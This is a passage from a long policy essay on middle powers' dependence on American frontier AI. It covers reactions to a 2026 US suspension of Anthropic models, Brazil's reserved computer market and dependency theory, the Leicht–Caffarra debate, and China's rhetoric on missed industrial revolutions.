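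The European Commission objected that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, asked for cooperation on powerful models and called Europe a trusted partner (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

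Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

President Emmanuel Macron of France was harsher, calling the American reaction "strictly nationalist", though he thought it good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI, according to Newsday. He warned that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, DW reported. At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, he discussed ways to release the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Sources quoted in The National (2026) presented such a partnership as a way to stop China from catching up with American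 and European technology. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, asked for "broad and inclusive" access to American models.

*What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) describes calls for European AI sovereignty from politicians both in Macron's party and on the nationalist right. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, was more sceptical. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), she said that if American models were only a few percentage points better, closing the gap might not justify the cost of a race. Her objection depends on that gap staying small.

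### What governments have done since

France's response is the best documented. Its domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that France cited the Anthropic case when it announced the change. But an intelligence agency is unlikely to choose a new data system in a few days, so the suspension probably strengthened the case for a decision already under way. Germany's domestic intelligence agency has also changed vendors, without any clear link to the events of June.

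The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the suspension. It envisages about €422 billion of investment over a decade, and one of its proposed laws aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. When Nolan wrote, the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. Britain has announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees no British model that competes with Fable 5 and doesn't expect the gap to close quickly.

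Some companies moved faster than governments. Alex Stamos, the security chief of an American software company, said businesses were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune (2026) argued that lifting the order could not repair the damage, because customers had learned that depending on American models for anything essential might be unwise.

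Even Britain's early access for testing has become less dependable. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first letting AISI test it, although similar American organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times. AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. This may be unrelated to the June order, and AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

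### Compared with a cut in nuclear fuel

The suspension took effect much faster than the fuel disputes of the 1970s, but customers could replace what they lost much more easily.

| | Enriched uranium in the 1970s | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of effect | Months or more, because reactors already held fuel | Under five hours |
| Stocks | Utilities could store fuel | Customers could keep earlier answers but not the model |
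| Other suppliers | Very few at first, and new plants took years to build | Slightly weaker models were available the same evening |
| Sectors touched directly | Electricity | Software, research, cyber defence and others at once |
| Legal notice | A public act of Congress and, for India, a regulator's ruling and a Senate vote | A confidential letter that took effect immediately |

A power reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel inside it, which gives a government time to negotiate or find another supplier. India had about two years to settle its dispute over Tarapur. An AI customer has no such time unless it has already downloaded an open-weight model.

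But a reactor without fuel eventually produces nothing, whereas a programmer who lost Fable 5 could carry on with Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Losing access would be much more damaging if Washington restricted every leading American model at once. Foreign customers would then have to use Chinese open-weight models or Mistral's, and the damage would depend on how far those lagged behind the American ones.

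### How much harm the suspension did

There is no established measurement of the economic damage, but it was probably very small. Fan and Nguyen estimate that AI saves time worth 3.4 per cent of GDP a year. At that rate, losing every AI system for the 19 days until Fable 5 returned would cost about 0.18 per cent of a year's GDP. If everybody used Fable 5, and it saved a tenth more time than the model that replaced it, the loss would be under 0.02 per cent of a year's GDP.

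The loss was probably smaller still, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals were piloting the model when access ended, but they had hardly had time to depend on it.

The harm to security is harder to estimate. DW reported that more than 170 technology executives had warned in an open letter that the order deprived defenders of their strongest tools. A defender could have missed a serious flaw in those weeks, and an average share of GDP would not reflect that risk. There is no public evidence that an attack succeeded because of the suspension.

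American customers lost the models too, which gave American companies a reason to press for a quick reversal. Tom's Hardware reports that the heads of Nvidia and Adobe were among those who talked to the administration. This pressure also helped foreign users, but that protection may not last. Americans lost service only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users, and Greenberg Traurig has advised companies to consider checking the nationality of people who use AI through their systems. With reliable checks, Washington could cut off only foreigners and would face less opposition at home. The partial restoration of 26 June already made this distinction by covering only American organisations.

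Washington cited a security risk and is not known to have demanded anything from its allies, so the episode is weak evidence that it would use access to AI to coerce them. But it shows that they had no guaranteed access. A government offered access in return for forgoing frontier development should therefore lower *p*, the chance in the acceptance test that the other side delivers. In the earlier invented example, cutting *p* from 50 to 20 per cent reduces the value of the package from 16 to 10. A state with no chance of reaching the frontier should still sign, but one that puts its chances above about 17 per cent should now refuse, compared with about 27 per cent before.

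## Brazil's protected computer industry and the digital colonialism critique

A country that doesn't trust foreign suppliers can try to make a technology itself. Brazil tried this with computers from 1977 until the early 1990s. The government kept foreign companies out of much of the market so that Brazilian engineers could learn to design computers, but buyers paid high prices for outdated machines. The policy drew heavily on dependency theory, a body of mostly Latin American work on why some countries stay behind while trading with richer ones. Critics of American technology companies now make a related argument under the name "digital colonialism".

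### What dependency theorists argued

In *The Economic Development of Latin America and Its Principal Problems* (1950), Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist at the United Nations, used British trade figures to argue that a given quantity of food and raw materials bought about a third less in manufactured goods in the late 1930s than in the late 1870s. This was puzzling because productivity had risen faster in factories, which should have made their products cheaper. Prebisch argued that workers in the industrial "centre" were organised well enough to turn higher productivity into higher pay. In the "periphery", a surplus of workers kept wages low, so higher productivity mostly made exports cheaper for foreigners.

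Hans Singer, another UN economist, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. He added that people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, so demand for farm exports grows slowly. He also thought a foreign-owned mine did little for its host country, because most of the profits and skilled jobs went to the investor's home country. Prebisch and Singer both wanted poor countries to industrialise while continuing to trade.

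Later research supports a weaker version of their claim. Enzo Grilli and Maw Cheng Yang found in 1988 that commodity prices had fallen by about 0.5 per cent a year relative to the prices of manufactured goods since 1900. Part of that fall may reflect improvements in the quality of manufactured goods, which price indices capture poorly.

Andre Gunder Frank went much further in *The Development of Underdevelopment* (1966). He argued that rich countries had made poor ones poor by drawing off their wealth, and denied that poor countries were at an early stage of the path rich ones had followed. He also argued that Latin America had industrialised most when wars and the Depression weakened its foreign ties. He therefore wanted to cut those ties. South Korea and Taiwan are difficult to reconcile with his argument, because they grew rich while trading heavily with the United States and Japan.

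In *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969), Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto argued that a dependent country could grow quickly even though its technology and many of its important investment decisions came from abroad. At the time, foreign companies were building cars in São Paulo and selling them to Brazilians. Cardoso and Faletto also thought politics inside each country affected who benefited, so dependence could take very different forms.

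Frank's theory would predict that countries using foreign AI get poorer, but there is no good evidence of that, and every region gains in the IMF's model. Cardoso and Faletto's version is much harder to dismiss, since a country can gain from foreign AI and still have little say over it. Prebisch's reasoning implies that importers benefit as long as AI prices keep falling, because AI companies are then passing their productivity gains on to buyers, much as coffee growers did.

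### How Brazil came to reserve its market

*A indústria de computadores* (Helena) traces the first plans for a national computer to the Brazilian Navy in the early 1970s. The Navy was buying British frigates with computers on board and disliked depending on foreign technicians to maintain them. University engineers and managers of state companies wanted Brazilian computers for their own reasons. According to *Reserva de mercado* (Marques, 2000), they all came to fear that if Brazil relied on computers but couldn't make them, it would have to pay whatever the few countries that could make them chose to charge.

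The engineers learned by figuring out how imported machines worked. A team at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro built a processor that sped up arithmetic on IBM computers, so their owners could put off buying new ones. The finance ministry's data-processing company designed a cheap system for typing in tax returns.

Selling a complete computer was harder. Foreign companies designed their machines at home and saw no reason to design them in Brazil, while Brazilian investors expected to lose any open competition with them. The government therefore let only Brazilian companies make minicomputers, which were mid-sized machines for offices and factories. In June 1977, according to the sociologist Peter Evans, it refused permission to IBM, Burroughs, NCR and others, and gave the business to five small new Brazilian companies. IBM could still make mainframes, the largest kind of computer.

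Brazil's Congress turned this policy into law in October 1984. The informatics law gave Brazilian companies the exclusive right to make and sell minicomputers and microcomputers and restricted foreign software, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Brazil Criticized for Aiding Computer Industry* (1987). The political scientist Jeff Seward notes that the law guaranteed the reserved market for eight years and that the main civilian parties that took over from the military in 1985 supported it.

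### What the protected companies achieved

The early results were better than the policy's later reputation suggests. Marques writes that in the early 1980s Brazil was one of the few countries where local companies supplied a significant part of the minicomputer market with their own brands and technology. They had started with licensed foreign designs, but their engineers learned enough to design complete systems, which came close to foreign ones in processing power and memory. Marques has a stake in this account, since he helped to run the policy and later headed Cobra, the state computer company. But his comparison with foreign systems comes from a 1984 study by the economist Paulo Tigre.

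Brazil did much worse in personal computers. Brazilian companies mostly copied IBM and Apple designs, so their products can be compared directly with American ones. Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, collected prices for 513 Brazilian models from a São Paulo newspaper between 1984 and 1992 and estimated how much features such as memory and disk capacity added to the price. They calculated that an average Brazilian computer of 1984 would have cost 53 per cent as much in the United States, so the Brazilian buyer paid about 87 per cent more for an equivalent machine.

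The industry did improve. After adjusting for quality, its prices fell by about 17 per cent a year until 1990. But American computers were improving too, and Brazil fell further behind. Brazilian buyers in 1985 got roughly the value for money that Americans had got in mid-1981, and by 1990 the lag was more than five years.

The rules caused trouble partly because they also protected component makers. Computer companies had to buy Brazilian parts such as transistors and picture tubes, which cost two to five times the world price. The high cost of computers hurt other industries, especially carmakers and other exporters that needed computer-controlled machine tools.

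Many people evaded the law, and by one estimate smuggled machines made up 65 per cent of the personal computer market in 1991. Large companies and government offices couldn't risk a raid, so they bought most of the legal machines. Seward adds that smuggling and copying also undercut the Brazilian companies that did serious research. By 1987 Colonel Edison Dytz, who had helped design the law, had become a harsh critic of the policy.

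Luzio and Greenstein (1995) estimate in their journal article that protection cost buyers almost 20 per cent of what Brazil spent on microcomputers. In an earlier working paper, they put the loss at about a third, or $143 million a year, so the exact figure is uncertain. Both estimates cover only buyers. A full accounting would subtract the profits of Brazilian companies and the value of the skills their engineers gained, then add the harm to industries that relied on computers.

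### American pressure and the end of the policy

President Reagan opened a trade investigation into the informatics policy in September 1985. Two years later, Brazilian officials refused to let local companies license Microsoft's MS-DOS operating system because a Brazilian company, Scopus, had written a compatible one. Reagan then threatened tariffs on about $105 million of Brazilian exports. Brazil loosened its software rules and the tariffs never took effect, but most of the reserved market survived. Evans (1989), in *Declining hegemony and assertive industrialization*, calls the conflict "acrimonious but inconclusive".

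The policy ended mainly because Brazilians turned against it, although American pressure helped. Fernando Collor, who became president in March 1990, had promised to phase it out by the end of 1992. Buyers stopped ordering Brazilian machines and waited for better ones. Local companies cut their prices sharply, and these now fell by about 15 per cent a quarter after adjusting for quality. The lag behind American computers shrank to about four years. Many engineers lost their jobs, and others became sales representatives for joint ventures with multinationals.

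Luzio and Greenstein consider the policy a clear failure because it produced neither technological independence nor competitive prices. Marques thinks the failure came later, because the microcomputer upset a plan designed for minicomputers and the military government's intelligence service took control of the policy from the engineers who had created it.

These accounts are partly compatible, because Luzio and Greenstein measured personal computers after 1984 and Marques's best evidence is about minicomputers before then. A small company could design a decent minicomputer for a few hundred customers. Personal computers used standard parts that foreign factories made by the million, and Brazil's market was too small for local manufacturers to match their costs.

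The reserved market may also have had lasting benefits that don't appear in price lists. A 1992 collection edited by Hubert Schmitz and José Cassiolato examined bank automation, where Brazilian companies did well. High inflation made banks eager to process payments quickly, and local engineers understood that need better than foreign suppliers did. Nobody has a reliable estimate of what those engineers would have accomplished without the reserved market.

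Marques points out that Japan and South Korea used protection to build successful computer industries, while India's attempt failed like Brazil's. One important difference is that South Korea pushed its companies to export, so they had to meet foreign standards, while Brazilian computer companies sold almost entirely at home.

### The digital colonialism critique

Michael Kwet, a scholar who has studied technology in South Africa, updated dependency theory in *Digital colonialism: US empire and the new imperialism in the Global South* (2019). He argues that American companies dominate other countries by controlling their software, hardware and network connections. He compares this infrastructure to colonial railways, which carried raw materials to the coast for the empire's benefit. When South African schools adopt Microsoft or Google products, children grow up using tools that their country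 can't inspect or change. Kwet proposes free software and locally controlled networks, which would be much cheaper than a national computer industry.

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue instead that companies treat records of daily life as a free resource, much as European empires treated other people's land. This "data colonialism" affects Americans and Europeans as well as Africans, so a country could suffer from it even if it led the world in AI. Kwet's argument is more relevant to junior status because it concerns one country's power over another.

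Writers have since applied these ideas to AI. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that middle-income countries could end up hosting data centres they don't govern and labelling data for low pay, while imported AI drives local companies out of business. Much of this can be checked with data, but some of it is a moral judgement.

| Concern | What researchers could measure | The moral question |
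|---|---|---|
| Data | How much local data improves a foreign model, and what the country receives for it | Whether people should own the records of their daily lives |
| Labour | Pay and conditions compared with similar local jobs | What share of the final value workers deserve |
| Rents | A foreign supplier's profits beyond what it needs to stay in business | Whether a large profit is unjust if the buyer also gains |
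| Standards | Error rates in local languages, and the cost of switching supplier | Whose values should shape a model's answers |
| Political leverage | How often a government restricts access, and what it obtains by doing so | Whether any country should hold such power over another |

The labour complaint has some of the clearest evidence. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI, which had agreed to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. The legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was then about $1.52. Some of the workers found the material traumatic. Whether this was exploitation depends on whether their pay is better compared with local wages or with the rate OpenAI agreed to pay Sama.

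The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* reports that the United States and China host around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, and that they released 73 cutting-edge AI models in 2024, compared with 13 from all other countries. But concentration alone doesn't show extraction, because a few companies can dominate a market and still earn little if they compete hard on price. Showing rents of the kind Kwet describes would require data on what foreign AI companies earn in a country and what they spend to serve it, which the companies don't publish.

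Political leverage has been easier to document since the suspension of June 2026. Neither the suspension nor the Kenyan wages shows that foreign AI makes a country poorer overall, which would be the equivalent of Frank's claim.

### Leicht and the permanent periphery

Leicht's 2026 Asterisk essay, *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, gives one of the most pessimistic accounts of junior status. Leicht assumes that AI keeps improving, that American developers take most of the gains, and that AI comes to dominate economies and strategy. Countries without a frontier developer would then keep growing at an ordinary pace while the leaders grew much faster. Their exports, such as Japanese machines and Milanese suits, would buy a shrinking share of the world's output, and they would gradually lose influence. His account is closer to Cardoso and Faletto's than to Frank's, because people on Leicht's periphery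 still get richer.

He worries that even a permanent two-month delay in access could have compounding effects. The delay alone would lower output by only about half a per cent in an economy growing at 3 per cent a year. His concern makes more sense in markets such as financial trading, where a firm with a slightly better model can take business from its competitors and use the profits to fund its next advantage.

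Leicht thinks that protection would make matters worse. If a government makes its companies use weaker domestic AI, their products become more expensive, so it has to protect those companies too, and then perhaps their customers. Meanwhile, the rest of the world keeps advancing, and reopening becomes more painful. He accepts that Taiwan and South Korea protected their industries and later returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the countries they had to catch up with, and today's ageing middle powers are not.

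He would rather see middle powers offer land, electricity and political support for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the models inside. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, similarly advise them to compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies. He also wants countries to strengthen their hold on things AI companies will still need, such as chip-making machines or factories that can build robots.

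Leicht was more ambitious in an interview with Tom Reed, where he proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is hard to reconcile with his statement in the essay that middle powers can't catch up, unless he means only countries acting alone.

### Caffarra's answer

Another of Leicht's essays, "Alliance Engine", recommends that European manufacturers combine their data and expertise with American models. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) replies in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* that this would move Europe's dependence "from the cloud into the factory". Once a manufacturer had built its operations around one company's model and data centres, switching would be very difficult, and the supplier could demand a growing share of the profits.

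In a second essay, *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, she argues that income goes to whoever has the better alternatives, whatever the original contract promised. Her example is companies that built their businesses on American search engines and app stores and expected fair treatment. She also thinks Leicht exaggerates the need for frontier models, because open-weight models have narrowed the gap and European companies already use them.

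Her word "vassalage" combines a prediction that American companies will keep most of the gains with a moral objection to Europe accepting a subordinate position. The objection would stand even if the prediction were wrong and Europeans earned more by accepting Leicht's deal.

Caffarra underestimates the value of contracts. Energy companies sign twenty-year supply contracts and take each other to arbitration over them. But a private contract is little help when the supplier's government intervenes. In *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, von Thun expects American cloud companies to put Washington's orders ahead of European rules, and Anthropic's quick compliance in June supports his prediction.

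### What the Brazilian record suggests

Brazil is good evidence for Leicht's claim that protection spreads. Brazilian protection began with minicomputers, extended to personal computers and their parts, and eventually raised costs for carmakers. The resulting lag of three to five years was much longer than the average of seven months by which Chinese AI models trail American ones.

Brazil's case is weaker evidence that the damage lasts. Leicht writes that Latin American protectionism failed very quickly, but Brazil's reserved computer market survived for about fifteen years. When the government ended it, Brazilians could buy foreign computers like anybody else, because foreign companies were eager to sell them. Leicht's fear that returning to foreign suppliers would be painful is more plausible for AI, where the leaders might refuse to sell their best systems or have too little compute to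 serve everyone.

European plans are also narrower than the Brazilian law. A rule that ministries must buy European AI would still let a factory use an American model, so it would harm exporters less, but it would probably do less to create a European competitor.

Caffarra is right that a buyer needs an alternative, but Brazil's computers were a poor one. If the local machine cost 87 per cent more than an equivalent American one, an American company allowed into the market could have charged nearly 87 per cent above the world price before its customers switched. Today's open-weight models give buyers a much stronger position, since they are cheap and only months behind the best models. Caffarra is probably right that Europe can manage without the best model for most factory work. Leicht has a better case in cyber defence, where a lag of a few months can be dangerous.

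She is less convincing when she says Europe must build its own "stack", from data centres to models. European companies would still need to import advanced chips. Governments that required them to use European chips before good ones existed would repeat the mistake Brazil made with transistors. Relying on Chinese open models is safer than renting American ones, but it would still leave Europe dependent.

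Leicht's data-centre deal would give the host country some leverage, since it could cut off the electricity. But the host would hesitate to do so if its own hospitals and factories relied on the data centre. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that middle powers first pool the essential goods they control, such as ASML's machines, and only then consider building a joint model. That could help, though it requires each country to put its most valuable exports at risk for the others.

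Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* takes a position between Leicht and Caffarra. It rejects self-sufficiency but recommends that middle powers have enough capacity and choice "to prevent dependence from becoming subordination". Brazil's early work fits that advice fairly well. The processor that kept old IBM machines useful was cheap, didn't force anyone to buy an inferior computer, and gave its owners a reason to refuse a bad offer. Today's equivalent might be a team that can adapt open models and move a hospital's systems from one supplier to another.

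How much a country should spend on this depends on the size of the frontier premium. Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, points out that governments could make a serious mistake either by ignoring a real danger or by deepening their dependence on American cloud companies to obtain models they didn't need.

Brazil had also refused for decades to join the NPT, which it considered discriminatory. It joined in 1998 under President Fernando Henrique Cardoso, the dependency theorist. By then Brazil had developed its own uranium enrichment, partly through a secret Navy programme, and the treaty let it keep that technology as long as it accepted inspections. A ban on frontier AI development would not give countries like Brazil a similar way to develop the technology for civilian use.

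## China's leaders on missed industrial revolutions

Brazil's computer engineers feared relying on a technology that only a few countries could make. Xi Jinping, China's leader since late 2012, has a similar fear about technology in general, which he links to the worst period in modern Chinese history. In the official account, China missed the industrial revolutions, grew weak and fell under foreign domination, so it must not miss the current technological revolution. A government that believed this would find junior status in AI very hard to accept.

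### The official account

Xi described China's missed industrial revolutions to the Communist Party's Central Committee on 12 November 2013, according to a collection of his remarks on science that a Party study office compiled in 2023. He said the Qing dynasty closed the country off from about 1750 to 1850 and missed the industrial revolution. In his account, invasion, corruption and war made it impossible to catch up for the next hundred years. Other East Asian economies then used a new wave of technology to develop in the 1960s and 1970s, while China was occupied with the Cultural Revolution. He credited the reforms that began in 1978 with letting China catch up.

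Chinese writers call the years from 1839 to 1949 the "century of humiliation". The period began with the First Opium War, which Britain won, and ended when the Communists took power. In between, Western powers and Japan repeatedly defeated China and imposed what Chinese people call the unequal treaties. Leung's China Daily column *China is well-placed for the Fourth and Fifth Industrial Revolutions* (2025) traces the humiliation directly to the Qing dynasty's failure to see the importance of the first industrial revolution. Schoolchildren learn a shorter version, "the backward will be beaten", according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *New round of techno-scientific revolution and industrial transformation*.

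This history is simplified, since the Taiping Rebellion of the 1850s and 1860s, which killed millions of Chinese people, also did a lot to weaken the dynasty. But Xi's version includes self-criticism as well as foreign aggression. He blames the Qing rulers for the first missed revolution and the Party's own Cultural Revolution for the last. By this account, a Chinese leader who signed away the right to develop frontier AI would be choosing to repeat the Qing rulers' mistake.

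Xi had already rejected copying foreign technology as a course for China, even though the East Asian economies he praised for seizing their chance had relied heavily on it. Their example may suggest that a country can do well by copying quickly. But in March 2013 Xi said that China had spent thirty years using other countries' technology, at first second-hand and later up to date. He warned that if it carried on, the gap would widen and China would be stuck for a long time at the low end of the world's division of labour. That September he described a vicious circle in which China imported a technology, fell behind and had to import again.

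He also said that when China was weak, everybody wanted to sell it technology, but now that it had developed, nobody did, for fear of making it stronger. He concluded that money could not buy core technologies. He said this more than nine years before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

Xi also compared a technological revolution to a sports competition that moves to a new venue, where anyone who stays at the old one gets left behind. Chinascope, an outlet critical of the Party, quotes a similar argument that new technology makes old skills less valuable, so emerging and developed countries often start level. By this reasoning, a latecomer could make up what Xi called the "lost two hundred years", but only if it moved early.

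### From science speeches to AI policy

Xi returned to the theme in May 2016, in *Build China into a World Leader in Science and Technology*. He told scientists that a country too slow to change could "miss an entire era" and that China would not advance by imitation. As examples, he said that the best foreign technology could explore for minerals at depths of 2,500 to 4,000 metres, while China's reached only 500, and that Chinese hospitals depended on imported high-end equipment.

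The government applied this thinking to AI the following year. China's State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) described AI as a "major strategic opportunity" and aimed to build a "first-mover advantage". China's AI was to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, achieve a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead the world by 2030, according to China Justice Observer's summary, *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

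In May 2018, as the first Trump administration was becoming more willing to cut off key components, Xi complained that other countries still controlled the core technologies China needed. In *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science*, he added that some historical crossroads come round again but others "can be fleeting". By June 2024, in *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference*, he listed many Chinese successes, including a Moon landing and a fourth-generation nuclear power plant, but still wanted more self-reliance.

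On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group of about two dozen people, held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject after one in October 2018. The readout, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), records that Xi told members to "face disparities head-on" and win superiority in AI. He wanted China to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software so that it would control the whole system. He also mentioned "unprecedented risks". Tom's Hardware reported that in January 2026 he called AI an "epoch-making" change and compared it to the industrial revolution.

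Xi told the history differently to foreigners. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he told an audience that included several foreign leaders that the steam engine, electricity and the internet had transformed the whole world (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He didn't mention the Qing dynasty or China's defeats. The closest he came was a call to prevent a "new historical injustice in AI", in a passage about helping developing countries. He used this more general complaint about injustice to win support abroad, and kept the history of humiliation for urging on Chinese officials and scientists.

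### What the history explains

China's AI policy has changed much more than its leaders' speeches have. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) divides the policy into four periods and argues that it depends on how strong Chinese leaders think the country's technology and economy are.

| Period | How leaders saw China's AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, but able to catch up | Steady growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
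| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Strict rules for algorithms and a crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and high youth unemployment | Softer rules, to help companies catch up |
| From early 2025 | At or near the frontier, after DeepSeek | Still weak | Faster adoption and more interest in global rules |

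The second period is the most revealing. The Party's main theory journal published Xi's 2018 warning about fleeting crossroads in March 2021, during the crackdown on technology companies. The government had stopped the payments company Ant Group from going public, and it fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. A government that feared missing a technological revolution above all else would probably have been gentler with its most successful technology companies. Singer and Sheehan think it felt it could be harsh because it believed China had largely caught up.

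ChatGPT ended that confidence. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules that would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data and their models' answers were true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Chinese academics and companies objected, and the final version in July was much softer. Youth unemployment had reached 21.3 per cent in June, so the government also had an economic reason to relent.

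The history therefore explains the goal better than it explains policy in any particular year. Chinese leaders wanted independence from foreign technology in all four periods, and they changed their minds mostly about how much control was feasible while they pursued it.

Even the goal has simpler explanations. Any government that lost access to advanced chips would want to make its own, and President Macron said much the same about AI models after only a few days of the American suspension in June 2026. A large country close to the frontier also doesn't need a painful history to refuse second place. Trump, whose country had no century of humiliation, has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

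China's leaders also emphasize adoption. Xi told the Politburo that Chinese AI should be strongly oriented towards applications, and he cited the country's factories, data and huge market as advantages. In Shanghai he promoted the "AI Plus" initiative and valued China's core AI industries at at least a trillion yuan. This emphasis resembles Jeffrey Ding's view that countries rise by spreading a technology through the whole economy. If Ding is right, China could get much of the economic benefit from models a few months old, and junior status would hurt it less than Xi's speeches imply. But Xi has never suggested that good adoption would make up for depending on foreign models.

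### Justification for a Chinese audience

The speeches are also political tools. In his 2016 speech for the Party's 95th anniversary, translated by the American think tank CSIS, Xi credited the Party with ending the unequal treaties and foreign privileges in China. In DigiChina's *Experts*, a commentary on one of Xi's later speeches, Abigail Coplin of Vassar College links Deng Xiaoping's 1978 speech to scientists with the Party's claim to legitimacy. If technological progress helps justify the Party's rule, leaders have a reason to talk about it whatever they privately believe.

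In May 2019, for example, the Trump administration barred the Chinese company Huawei from buying American components without permission. The next day, state media prominently featured a speech from more than three years earlier in which Xi had called weak innovation the "Achilles heel" of the economy. The propaganda authorities probably ordered the coverage, according to Reuters' *Lack of innovation is 'Achilles heel' for China's economy, Xi says* (2019). An accompanying article told Party members to prepare for a "great struggle" and reassured them that the economy was strong. The journal issue that carried both pieces must have been ready before the Huawei decision, but the trade war was already under way.

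The story may still be sincere. Xi made the same argument in closed Party meetings in 2013, when he had less need to prepare the public for a trade war. Propaganda can also restrict the government that uses it. A Party that takes credit for abolishing unequal treaties would have trouble defending a new treaty that explicitly gave China junior status. Because it controls the press, it could probably win public support for a compromise with vague or equal wording, but a formal ban that applied to China and exempted the United States would be hard to disguise.

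For the acceptance test, Xi's distrust of foreign suppliers may matter more than his view of the Qing. Suppose he were certain that the United States would not deliver the AI access it promised in a treaty. In the earlier invented example, the package China gets for signing would then be worth 6 instead of 16, and China should refuse it if its chance of reaching the frontier were above 10 per cent. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so China's chance is surely higher than that.

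### Complaints of "AI hegemony"

Chinese officials repeated their objections to unequal treatment several times in the summer of 2026. On 5 June the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that AI was "not the exclusive preserve of major powers" and asked for a non-discriminatory environment for developing it. Zhao (2026), in *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*, reports that she also called for dialogue. In Shanghai, Xi opposed "overstretching" national security in AI and putting one country's security above others'. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, describe this as a longstanding Chinese complaint and discuss it in the context of American restrictions on technology exports.

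The angriest statement came on 27 July, after American officials talked of punishing Chinese companies for distilling American models. China's commerce ministry called the threats a typical form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry argued that some Chinese models had already reached leading levels and, without offering evidence, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too. It threatened to take all necessary measures in response to any real harm, then asked Washington for more dialogue on AI.

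The Chinese government's statements about its technological position are partly bargaining. Xi tells Chinese scientists that foreigners still control important technologies, while his commerce ministry tells foreigners that Chinese companies don't need to steal anything. Both can be true of different technologies, since China is weaker in chips than in AI models, but the government chooses what to tell each audience to suit its own interests.

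China doesn't object to every restriction on AI exports. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments on the Shanghai speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions press reports that Beijing might limit access to its own open-weight models. She can't tell whether the motive would be safety or keeping know-how from leaking out. China also joined the NPT as one of the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons, so it has accepted a treaty with unequal terms when those terms favored it. Its complaints about discrimination are therefore a much better guide to what it would refuse for itself than to what it might ask of others.

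Some leaders of American AI companies called in September for slower frontier development, but there is no well-documented official Chinese reply. When Trump met Xi at the White House that month, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Any Chinese official considering a mutual slowdown therefore had good reason to doubt that the United States would take part.

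### Signs of flexibility

Chinese officials have been warning about AI for several years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". China also signed the Bletchley Declaration that year, agreeing with the United States and others that countries should address many AI risks together. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Two months later Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

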